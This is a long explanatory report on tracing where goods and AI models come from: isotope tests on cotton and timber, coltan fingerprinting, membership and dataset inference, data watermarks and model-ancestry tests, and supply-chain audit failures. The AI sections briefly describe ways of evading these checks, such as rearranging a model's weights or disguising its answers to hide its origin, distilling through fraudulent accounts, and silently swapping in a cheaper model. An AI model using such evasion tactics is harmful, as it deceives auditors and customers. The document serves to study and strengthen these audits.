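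Customs said at the time that isotope testing was not yet routine and that a test alone was not enough to clear a detained shipment. Requiring more than a test is sensible because a result "consistent with" Texas may also be consistent with somewhere else, and one shirt may not represent the whole container.

Cost is another obstacle. According to Barnabi in *Testing reveals cotton sourced from forced labor in China available for purchase*, the 86 tests cost $1.3 million, or about $15,000 each. At that price, testing each of the 17,651 shipments detained from October 2024 through April 2026 once would have cost about $267 million. A large programme would presumably pay less per test, but customs would still have to choose which goods to sample.

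### Birch after the invasion of Ukraine

The EU has banned imports of Russian wood since July 2022. Earthsight's *Blood-Stained Birch* (2025), an undercover investigation, estimated that sanctioned Russian and Belarusian wood with a retail value of over €1.5 billion had entered the EU since then. It found that traders were laundering birch plywood through other countries. In October 2026 Forest Trends, which tracks such cases, still described Turkey as a back door into the EU.

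Belgium has used isotope evidence against illegal Russian timber imports. After the authorities seized a large volume of plywood, the wood-testing service ENFORCE examined it with a method that relies on reference samples from World Forest ID (ENFORCE, *Origin detection of illegal Russian timber imports*, 2024).

World Forest ID also tested products on sale in Britain and found false harvest locations in some FSC-certified goods, including birch from countries bordering Russia and Belarus. FSC (2025) called the evidence "troubling" but said it could not identify the companies responsible because World Forest ID had anonymised the samples. A laboratory can show that labels are false without giving the certifier enough information to punish anyone.

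FSC also checked the 2023 transaction records of 665 companies that trade in certified birch panels. It found no evidence that they had bought from Russian companies after FSC withdrew from Russia in April 2022. But some companies had falsified documents, and others gave up their certificates after the check began, possibly to avoid handing over data. This weakens the finding, since a smuggler with convincing false documents would also leave no record of a Russian purchase.

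FSC identified Russian wood that companies had bought before April 2022 and sold later, which its rules allow. An isotope test cannot distinguish this old stock from newly smuggled wood, because it shows where a tree grew but not when someone bought the timber. But buying the wood before April 2022 would not excuse a label that named the wrong country.

### Blends, missing samples and a shared belt of rock

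Two-thirds of the Xinjiang-positive products in the retail survey also contained cotton from other regions, according to Fashion Dive. Blending pulls the isotope ratio towards an average. If a share *f* of the cotton comes from region A and the rest from region B, the blend's value is roughly

*δ* = *fδ*ₐ + (1 − *f*)*δ*ᵦ,

where *δ* (delta) is the usual way to express an isotope ratio relative to a standard. As an illustration, suppose cotton from A has a value of −80 and cotton from B has −40. An equal blend has −60, which could match pure cotton from a third region. Measuring several elements helps, because the blend would have to match the third region on all of them.

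Small amounts are harder to detect. If only 5% of the fibre came from A, the value would be −42, a shift that ordinary variation in B's cotton could hide. If A were Xinjiang, the shirt would be illegal in the United States but could still pass the test.

Reference collections have large gaps. Mortier and colleagues had only 24 Russian samples, all left over from earlier projects and none from central or eastern Russia. They had only ten Hungarian birches, which may explain why their test rejected genuine Hungarian wood more often than genuine wood from other countries. Worldwide, reference data on geographic origin exist for only a small proportion of priority timber species, according to *Geographical Authentication of Aquilaria sinensis*.

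Coltan from Rwanda may be hard to distinguish from coltan from the DRC, because both countries lie on the same belt of ancient rock. *Congo’s Minerals or Rwanda’s Resource Nationalism?* explains that this belt runs from Katanga in the south to southern Uganda. Ores along it can share some features. For example, Gäbler and colleagues found similar gallium content in tin ore from two Rwandan deposits and suggested that both had formed from similar rock. But the ores differed in uranium content, so a test that used several elements could still tell them apart.

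According to BGR, the fingerprint can even reliably separate coltan from digging sites a few hundred metres apart. If so, the border matters less than it seems, provided the papers name a mine. A claim that a bag is simply "Rwandan" would be much harder to disprove, because an analyst would have to rule out every mine in Rwanda, including any unsampled ones.

BGR's *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint* says inspectors should take samples between the mine and the local exporter, before the exporter blends bags into a container load. The grains don't survive smelting, so a journalist can't test a phone bought in a shop this way and would need access to bags in the producing region.

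### Rwanda's refusal

According to BGR's *Analytical Fingerprint (AFP) in Rwanda*, Rwanda's mining authorities helped build the reference collection by taking more than 500 samples from the country's mines, and a laboratory to prepare them opened in Kigali in 2013. Another laboratory, in Dar es Salaam, could run the full analysis from 2018. Under the regional certification scheme, mines that refused reference sampling risked a warning status.

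But Rwanda repeatedly refused to let anyone use the fingerprint to check shipments, according to Global Witness, whose source is an unnamed expert involved in the matter. The tool had cost millions of dollars, and nobody ever used it for its intended purpose. Rwanda questioned its reliability.

Those doubts had some basis, because the method makes mistakes and its own developers ran the published tests. Global Witness says that experts broadly accept the fingerprint as precise, but the two papers it cites also come from scientists who worked on the method. An independent body could have addressed the problem with a blind trial, sending the laboratory unmarked bags from known Rwandan and Congolese mines and counting the errors.

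Rwanda's defenders point to its record on certification. An opinion piece in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, cites the country's 2012 regulations, which brought the regional scheme into national law. The refusal does not contradict that record, because BGR had designed the fingerprint as an optional part of certification. Mines had to contribute reference samples, but the scheme did not require fingerprint tests on shipments.

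BGR saw the risk as early as 2010. In its *Coltan fingerprint*, BGR expert Frank Melcher called political will "a major factor", and the agency noted that the countries involved would have to authorise the system.

Laboratories usually measure the tantalum content of coltan before export to set the price, so simpler evidence was also available. Global Witness saw one result of over 41%, much higher than is typical for Rwandan ore. The testing company, Alex Stewart International, declined to comment. A high grade is a good reason to ask for a fingerprint, though it does not prove that the ore was Congolese.

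An origin test needs reference samples and the right to sample the goods. Buyers could secure that right by contract. A smelter could refuse any coltan that arrived without a sealed sample from each lot, taken by an independent inspector before the exporter mixed the lots. Rwanda could still keep those inspectors out, but its exporters would then lose the sale.

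## Testing models for their training data and ancestry

Training leaves traces in a model, much as rain leaves traces in cotton, so an investigator can test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's records. The investigator needs one test for whether the developer used a certain text and another for whether it built on someone else's model, because either can be true without the other. For example, a developer could train a model from scratch on pirated novels, or take a competitor's model and train it further on only licensed text.

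### Comparing a text with unseen text

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It usually starts from the loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *P*(token | all earlier tokens),

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Models tend to predict a text better after training on it. They also predict clichés well, wherever they meet them, so a low loss proves little by itself. The tester compares it with the loss on similar texts that the developer did not use.

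Researchers often score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites reported scores of about 0.8 for several earlier tests.

Those scores were misleading because the two groups of texts differed in other ways. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as training data and text from after 2023 as unseen data, so a test could score well by detecting dates and mentions of recent events. In later trials that drew both groups from the same source and period, most tests did barely better than guessing.

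The most careful trial so far is *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026). It uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers released all their training data. Shi and colleagues compared texts from the training data with unseen texts, matching the two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They removed unseen texts that shared too many sequences of 13 word pieces with the training data. As a check, they trained a simple classifier to separate the groups by their words alone, without using the model, and it did no better than chance.

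On these matched texts, two of the 18 methods tied for the best average AUC, at 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest tested, divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with an ordinary program. Results depended heavily on the kind of text. On a well-known set of school maths problems, the better methods averaged 0.88, and the compression method reached 0.99 on the largest model. The better methods averaged 0.62 on ordinary web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the groups, some scores rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42.

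Hayes and colleagues used far more compute, training over 4,000 reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn how each text affects the loss. Even then, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. For one small model, halving the developer's data and training on every text twice raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74, so repetition makes detection easier. But as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out, an auditor testing a single deployed model cannot train reference models.

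The signal also fades as training continues. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) mixed 500 Wikipedia texts into the further training of a small model. The best test had an AUC of 0.85 when that training also included 500 million tokens of other text, and 0.55 when it included 5 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

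### A million texts and 10,000 false hits

An average such as AUC can hide how often a test makes false accusations. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for judging tests by how much they detect at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

Suppose a publisher tests a million articles with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the developer used none of them, the test still flags about 10,000. If the developer used 10,000 of them, the test correctly flags about 500, assuming it detects 5% of the articles used. An AUC of 0.68 implies roughly that detection rate if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

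| Articles the developer used | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 9,900 | 5% |
| 500,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

The same hit is therefore much better evidence when the developer probably used the text anyway.

In a real dispute, nobody knows the false-positive rate of a membership test. To measure it, the tester would have to train the same model many times without the disputed text and count how often the test wrongly flagged that text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model, because they do not know the rest of the training data and could not afford the training. It concludes that no ordinary membership test can be convincing proof, however good the method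 becomes.

### Pooling the evidence

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. It adds up many weak signs that individual items were in the training data and compares the total with that from a similar collection the developer could not have seen.

Pooling helps a great deal. Suppose training lowers the loss on each article by a tenth of the normal spread (one standard deviation) between articles. With *n* articles in each collection, the difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is about

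*z* = 0.1 × √(*n* ÷ 2).

A hundred articles give *z* = 0.7, which could easily be luck, but five thousand give *z* = 5, which would happen by luck about once in 3.5 million tries.

But pooling magnifies any other difference between the collections by the same amount. If the newspaper compares its published articles with unpublished drafts, and the drafts are slightly clumsier, 5,000 of them could produce a *z* of 5 even if the developer never trained on the articles. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that a dishonest owner could choose mismatched texts on purpose. Few authors also keep a matching set of unpublished work.

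Zhang and colleagues add the objection that better matching can't remove a published book's influence on the rest of the web. If J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, with "Leo Osborne" an equally likely choice, a model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because so many other people have written about Harry Potter since the books were published.

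Some researchers generate the missing comparison set with another model. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generators and estimates what share of a collection the developer used. For one model, the average error was about 6 percentage points, and a test on 1,000 images took under an hour on one processor. The paper does not show that the method works for text. Other methods, including those in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) and *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025), need only the model's written answers, not its token probabilities.

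### Planting a random marker

A publisher can solve the error-rate problem by preparing before publication. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, propose the following test:

1. The publisher draws one random string of characters from a large set of possible strings and keeps a record of the draw.
2. It hides the string in many web pages, where a crawler will collect it but readers will not see it.
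3. Later it measures a suspect model's loss on that string and on many others from the same set.
4. If the planted string has one of the lowest losses, the model has probably seen it.

The publisher chooses the planted string at random from *m* possible strings, so a model that never saw it is no more likely to rank it highly than any of the others. If the publisher makes an accusation only when the planted string ranks among the top *k*, the false-positive rate is at most *k* ÷ *m*. With 100,000 strings and a cut-off of ten, that is one in 10,000. The publisher can calculate this without knowing anything about the developer's data or methods. A meaningless string is also less likely than a Harry Potter novel to inspire other web pages.

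However, the model has to see the marker often. Wei and colleagues tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on random-looking codes already in its training data, and could reliably detect those that had occurred at least 90 times. A newspaper can easily plant a string in 90 articles, but a novelist with one book may struggle. Nobody can add a marker to copies of a book that pirates made years ago, and a developer's routine data cleaning may remove hidden strings. The data company that paraphrased the novelist's chapters would also have dropped them.

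Shetty and colleagues put the marker into the wording. A language model writes several paraphrases of each document, and the publisher releases one that is about as predictable as the original. If the suspect model was trained on the released version, it should predict that version better than an older model does. The method detected collections that made up less than 0.001% of the training text, using 500 samples each. Its error rate is less reliable than that of a random string, because the method assumes that the older model is a good stand-in for the suspect model before training. Novelists may also object to a program rewriting their sentences.

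*Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a similar test that needs only the suspect's written answers, for data used in fine-tuning.

### Getting a model to recite

Word-for-word reproduction is simple evidence, and often the most persuasive in court. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, distinctive passage verbatim, chance is not a plausible explanation. *The New York Times* used long extracts from its articles as evidence of this kind when it sued OpenAI in 2023. Zhang and colleagues accept such extraction as sound proof that a model was trained on a text if the passage is long and hard to guess and the prompt does not give it away.

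This test doesn't work for most texts, since models rarely memorise one that appears only a few times in their training data, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the developer left the work out. Even a successful attempt doesn't identify which copy the model learned from. The passage could have come from the publisher's website, a pirate library or a forum where a reader had pasted it, and the difference may matter legally, as it did in the Anthropic books case.

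### Ancestry in the weights

Ancestry is easier to prove than the use of a single book, at least when the tester has both models' weights. The layers of a language model contain thousands of hidden units, small components whose order is arbitrary. Training starts from random numbers, so if two developers train models separately, unit 57 in one has no special resemblance to unit 57 in the other, even if they use the same data. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order, so unit 57 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 57 in the original.

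Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a test. They compare every unit in a layer of model A with every unit in the same layer of model B, and pair them off to make the pairs as similar as possible. Then they check whether the paired units are in the same positions. If the layer has *h* units and unit *i* of model A pairs with unit π(*i*) of model B, the agreement is

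*r* = 1 − 6 × the sum of (*i* − π(*i*))² ÷ (*h*(*h*² − 1)).

*r* is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. Because the starting numbers were random, the tester can calculate exactly how often unrelated models would agree this well by chance.

The researchers compared 21 public models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test still linked one model to Llama 2 after its developers had copied Llama 2 and trained the copy on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as in Llama 2's own training. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not link them.

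An owner who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat this version of the test by rearranging the model's internals without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that tolerates such changes and also works on models with different designs. It lacks the first version's exact error rate, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked as expected.

Newer methods look for other traces in the weights or internal activity. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses quirks that come from a model's random initial weights, and includes tests on versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on up to 500 billion tokens. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern linked with refusing a request, and matched all 76 derived models to the right one of six families. Because this test always assigns a model to the closest known family, it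 would need a minimum score to avoid falsely matching a model from a seventh. Tests that trace ore to its mine need the same safeguard for ore from an unsampled mine.

### Ancestry from answers alone

Commercial developers rarely publish their models' weights, so outsiders often have to work from a model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent and counts how often both produce the same next token. The test also compares the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors, and it reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

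With 3,000 prompts per model, between 90% and 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The benchmarks covered more than 600 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With more prompts, the test found more true descendants but also wrongly matched more models that were merely similar. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls on the more varied benchmark, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct. If a coding model's only controls are general chatbots, any other coding model will look like a relative.

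Without good controls, similar answers are weak evidence that one model was made from another. Zhu and colleagues found that, by one common measure, Llama 2 was less similar to Code Llama, which Meta made from it, than to the first Llama, which was trained separately.

| Test | What the tester needs from the suspect | What else the tester needs | Size of trial | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
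| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | The other model's weights | 210 pairs | Found all 69 related pairs |
| *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* | Internal activity | Fingerprints of possible parents | 76 derived models | 100% in the right family |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to 3,000 prompts | Answers from possible parents and controls | Over 600 models | 90–95% of matches correct; 80–90% of descendants found |
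| *One Token Is Enough* (2026) | One-token answers | Answers from known families | 163 models | 59.5% in the right family, against 18.4% by chance |

The methods published since then differ in what they require. *Stemma* (2026) needs token probabilities from the possible parent but only text from the suspect model. *TokenPrint* (2026) runs each model only 250 times and treats its results as leads for closer investigation, which seems the right use for this kind of test. Nikolić and colleagues and *Stemma* both assume that the suspect model's owner is not trying to fool the test. A dishonest owner could disguise the model's answers or train it further, though heavy disguise tends to make a product worse.

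### The order of the training data

The developer of a parent model often has one more piece of evidence, the order of the model's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorize texts from later in training slightly better than earlier ones. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing shows faintly beneath the new.

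The developer takes a sample of its training texts and measures how well the suspect model predicts each one. It then calculates the correlation between those scores and the texts' positions in its own training run. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model would predict later texts better than earlier ones only by chance. The random order therefore serves the same purpose as a planted marker, and the tester can again calculate the error rate exactly.

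The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many texts. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was about one in 100 million or less. Three of the weakest results came from models whose further training had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text.

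The test also revealed an apparently false label. According to its documentation, the developers of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, removed duplicate texts from its training data. But the model's memory matches the order of the original data, duplicates included, and the probability of such a match occurring by chance is about 10⁻⁶⁰.

Kuditipudi and colleagues adapted the method for developers who have only text that someone may have produced with their model, such as social media posts. One version needed over a million tokens to give reasonably strong evidence. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order.

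Both versions require the training order, which few companies want to publish. The researchers suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that a third party can check the result.

### Pangu, Composer and a leaked model

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The group's paper on weight fingerprints, cited in *modelDNA* (2026), compared how widely the weights varied from layer to layer in the two models and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied training Pangu on top of another company's model. Critics objected that the same measure also gave high correlations for models with no known connection, and the public exchange ended without agreement.

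A correlation of 0.927 means little until someone shows how high unrelated models score. Zhu and colleagues' second test would be a better way to settle the matter, because it can compare models of different designs and both companies had released their weights.

The dispute over Cursor's Composer 2 ended much faster and did not require a statistical test. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, launched the model in March 2026 without naming the model it had started from. Within days a user found an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi and said that most of the compute had gone into its own further training. Moonshot said the use was authorised through a commercial partner.

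In an earlier case, someone leaked a model called Miqu in 2024, and the French company Mistral then acknowledged that it had trained the model from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues' weight test independently confirmed the connection.

### Why distillation is the hardest case

A model that a company distils from a competitor's answers can start from new random weights, so there is no reason to expect its hidden units to line up with those of the competitor's model. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a pair as independent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) also treats distilled copies as unrelated. Its test on small language models uses 45 pairs, of which 24 should come out as unrelated, and three of those 24 are distilled copies. A weight test that clears a distilled model has therefore worked correctly, but its result doesn't show whether the model was trained on the competitor's answers,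 which is what the competitor cares about.

Tests on answers have a better chance of detecting a link, because the new model learned from the other model's answers. *TokenPrint* can compare models that share no weights, and other detectors look for signs that a model was trained on the output of one particular model. But two models may also give similar answers because their developers used similar data. The web contains a lot of text that people produced with ChatGPT, so a model trained on an ordinary crawl could end up answering somewhat like ChatGPT even if its developer never sent ChatGPT a prompt.

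US laboratories have accused Chinese rivals of large-scale distillation, partly to get around chip controls. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this since early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Sharif's draft describes and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified the companies mainly from internet addresses and other account records. Such records can show who collected the answers, but they don't show how much of the material ended up in a finished model, and outsiders could not check them.

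A developer could make distillation easier to prove by marking its model's answers. If the model favours certain words according to a secret random key, a competitor's model trained on those answers may pick up the same slight preference, and the developer can calculate how often such a preference would appear by chance. *Leave No TRACE* uses this effect to detect fine-tuning on marked datasets. A positive result would show that the competitor had trained on marked text, though the text might have come from the open web. Account records and a marked answer together would make a much stronger case than either alone.

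### Who holds the samples

Like geologists who fingerprint ore, model testers need both reference samples and access to what they are testing, but different people hold them. An author has the disputed book but rarely a comparable set of texts that the model was not trained on. A developer that suspects copying has its own model's weights and training order, which are excellent reference samples, but usually lacks the weights of the suspected copy.

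Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it for as long as they like, just as journalists can buy a shirt and send it to a laboratory. The owner of a closed model decides what outsiders can measure, and can withhold the token probabilities that many of the data tests need. Shetty and colleagues suggest that a neutral expert, perhaps one appointed by a court, could be given access to them. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough. A company that wants to sell in Europe therefore has less room to refuse testing than Rwanda, which could turn the geologists away.

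The expert would still have to know that the model under test is the one customers use. Tian (2026) studied a similar problem in *Contagious Fingerprints*. A reseller can answer the first few messages with the expensive model a customer paid for, then switch to a cheaper one, which tends to imitate the style of the conversation so far. After one such switch, a classifier's detection score fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Other tests, set up on fresh conversations, wrongly flagged models that had not been switched when the conversations were long, in some cases every time.

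Tian avoids this problem by giving the genuine model the same conversation and checking whether the suspect model's reply fits among the genuine model's replies. In trials on two closed models, this method raised false alarms 5.6% of the time and detected 81% of the sessions in which the model had been switched after four replies. A court's expert could use it to compare the model a developer hands over with the one the developer sells.

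## Auditors, and the outsiders who found what audits missed

Most inspectors in commodity supply chains get their work from the companies they inspect, unlike a court's expert, who does not depend on the developer for her next job. In a third-party audit, an outside firm checks a factory, mine or smelter against a written standard, and buyers or regulators who cannot visit rely on its report. The audited company usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

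Such audits can fail for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. An auditor may go easy on a paying client. Managers who know the date of a visit can prepare for it. The standard may leave out the harm that matters. Workers may risk their jobs or their freedom by speaking honestly.

### Certified factories

In August 2012, the Italian firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under the labour and safety standard SA8000. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Under SA8000 the factory hires the certifier, and RINA had left the inspection to a local subcontractor. Survivors told reporters that managers knew about inspections in advance and threatened to dismiss workers who told the truth.

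A Pakistani court later convicted two men of deliberately starting the fire, and RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths. Arson doesn't explain why the people inside couldn't get out.

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,134 people. Auditors had visited at least two of its garment factories under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a programme of European retailers. The programme said afterwards that its audits did not cover whether buildings were sound. Even an honest auditor on a surprise visit could have completed the audit correctly without noticing that the owner had added floors illegally.

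Clothing brands and trade unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, under which engineers, rather than auditors, inspected factories. By late 2014 the engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems.

Falsified records are a more routine problem. Sarosh Kuruvilla (2021), in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*, analysed more than 40,000 labour audits and found that about 45% relied on falsified or unreliable information. Some factories keep a second set of time sheets for inspectors. Advance notice makes this easier, but surprise visits alone won't solve the problem, because a manager can keep false books all year. The inspector has to compare the books with something the manager doesn't control, such as what workers say about their hours.

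In Xinjiang, auditors could not rely on what workers told them. US agencies warned in July 2020 that the authorities there had reportedly detained and threatened auditors and made them use government interpreters. That September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that five auditing organisations, including Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD and RINA, would no longer do labour audits in the region. Changing how auditors were paid would not have made it safe for workers to complain through a government interpreter. By leaving, the auditors gave buyers more useful information than more clean reports would have. Their departure helps explain why US importers try to prove that their cotton came from elsewhere.

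### What makes auditors report more

It is hard to separate these causes by studying a single disaster, since several were present at once at Ali Enterprises. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) compared nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Audit teams reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when a member had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

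These are counts of reported violations, not actual ones. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might run better factories, and statistical adjustment can only partly rule that out. An experiment can rule it out more fully by assigning the payment rules at random.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly third-party pollution audits of its dirtier plants since 1996. An audit team needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants hired and paid the auditors. They reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

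Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
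2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same places in the plant and without warning. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

For each pollutant *p*, the score behind the fourth rule was

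Δₚ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings.

The researchers separately averaged the scores for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A perfect match scores zero, and an auditor who reports too little pollution gets a negative score. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

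Back-checks at this rate are hard to evade. If a team falsified its readings at all 15 of its plants and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the team would have a 96% chance of facing at least one.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules cut the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

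About six months after the last audits, surveyors found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the other group. The dirtiest plants had improved the most. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants risked the largest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

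The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the rules depend on each other. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor who faced back-checks would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants hired their own auditors.

Plants in both groups still had advance notice of the auditors' own visits, so they could run their filters harder on those days. False reports fell anyway, which suggests that payment and back-checks can do much to reduce them without surprise audits.

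Gujarat's audit system also had advantages that others may lack. A second team could repeat the measurements soon afterwards, the results could be compared with a numerical limit, and the regulator was willing to punish violations.

### Eight smelters that passed

Mineral audits concentrate on smelters, the choke point between many mines and many manufacturers. Under the OECD's guidance, smelters should collect detailed information about their suppliers and undergo regular audits. The Responsible Minerals Initiative runs the leading audit programme, which examines smelters' due diligence systems and processes.

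Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of the coltan Rwanda exported between January 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. All eight passed the programme's assessments in 2024 and 2025. Seven of the audits covered at least part of the period after the armed group M23 captured the Rubaya mines. According to Global Witness, at least four of the smelters had probably processed coltan from those mines.

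The audit reports for two of the Chinese smelters, Jiujiang Jinxin and Ximei, indicated that they did not buy from high-risk areas. Trade records suggested that both had bought Rwandan coltan during the assessment period.

An auditor could have followed the programme's rules and still missed this ore. A smelter that buys from a high-risk area has to assess whether the mine could have produced what it bought, and the auditor reviews that assessment. But the auditor usually doesn't know what other smelters bought from the same mine. Several auditors can each approve a plausible purchase even though together the purchases exceed what the mine produced, as can happen when two importers declare the same cocoa farm. The Initiative oversees all these audits and would be well placed to add up the purchases if smelters agreed to share the figures.

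The Initiative called the criticism of its audits unfounded. It said that Global Witness had ignored the long delays between mining and delivery, and mentioned at least one shipment that had spent more than a year in a warehouse. It would not identify that shipment, citing confidentiality. Because of such delays, an assessment might not yet have covered the ore in question. The Initiative also said that much of the evidence dated from before the conflict escalated, and that it had worked to explain the limits of its assessments.

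A delay could explain why an audit missed one delivery, but it is a less convincing explanation for Jiujiang Jinxin, which received coltan in both 2023 and 2024 from a trader that handled much of one Rwandan exporter's supply. The objection about dates is stronger, because coltan that left Rubaya before April 2024 did not finance M23's control of the mines. However, UN experts had already reported other armed groups there in 2023.

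Jiujiang Jinxin and two other Chinese smelters denied buying conflict minerals. The Kazakh smelter, Ulba, confirmed that it had bought coltan from a trader now under US sanctions, but denied that the coltan was connected to the conflict. It said it had stopped buying from the region in May 2024.

Companies further down the chain take reassurance from these audits. Samsung told Global Witness that it had no concerns about its dealings with one of the smelters, and cited the smelter's audit.

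### Certificates as evidence

European authorities give certificates different weight under different laws. The EUDR lets an operator use information from a certification scheme when it assesses risk, but only if that information meets the law's own requirements. A certificate for sustainable cocoa does not replace the coordinates of the plot where the cocoa was grown. An inspector can still ask for the satellite evidence, and the operator remains responsible if the certificate turns out to be wrong. That seems sensible, since laboratory tests found that some FSC-certified wood had been sold with false harvest locations.

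The EU's minerals regulation gives schemes a larger role. In 2025 the EU recognised the Responsible Minerals Initiative's audit programme, so importers that rely on it can claim to have met their due diligence obligations, according to Global Witness. National authorities can still inspect those importers, but officials have less reason to ask about a particular mine when the importer relies on a recognised scheme.

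The Initiative has also shaped what companies ask their suppliers. Companies founded it in 2008, and it had more than 400 corporate members by 2023. Sarfaty and Deberdt describe in *Supply Chain Governance at a Distance* how it filled a gap left by the US Dodd-Frank Act, which didn't explain in enough detail how to trace minerals abroad. Its templates became the dominant standard for complying with section 1502 of the act, and the EU has recommended such industry templates for its own minerals regulation.

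Sarfaty and Deberdt, one of whom had worked with the Initiative as a researcher and consultant, interviewed its staff, company representatives and independent members of its committees. They looked most closely at an online tool that companies use to assess their own risks across 15 minerals and metals. They found some of its categories vague, and nobody independently verified the companies' answers. They argue that such tools let companies look responsible while distancing themselves from what their suppliers do.

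A common template saves a supplier with 200 customers from facing 200 questionnaires, and Sarfaty and Deberdt themselves call the tools helpful guidance. But legislators left the details open, and the companies that had to comply ended up writing them. The European Commission avoided this problem with AI training data by writing the summary form itself.

### Who found the failures

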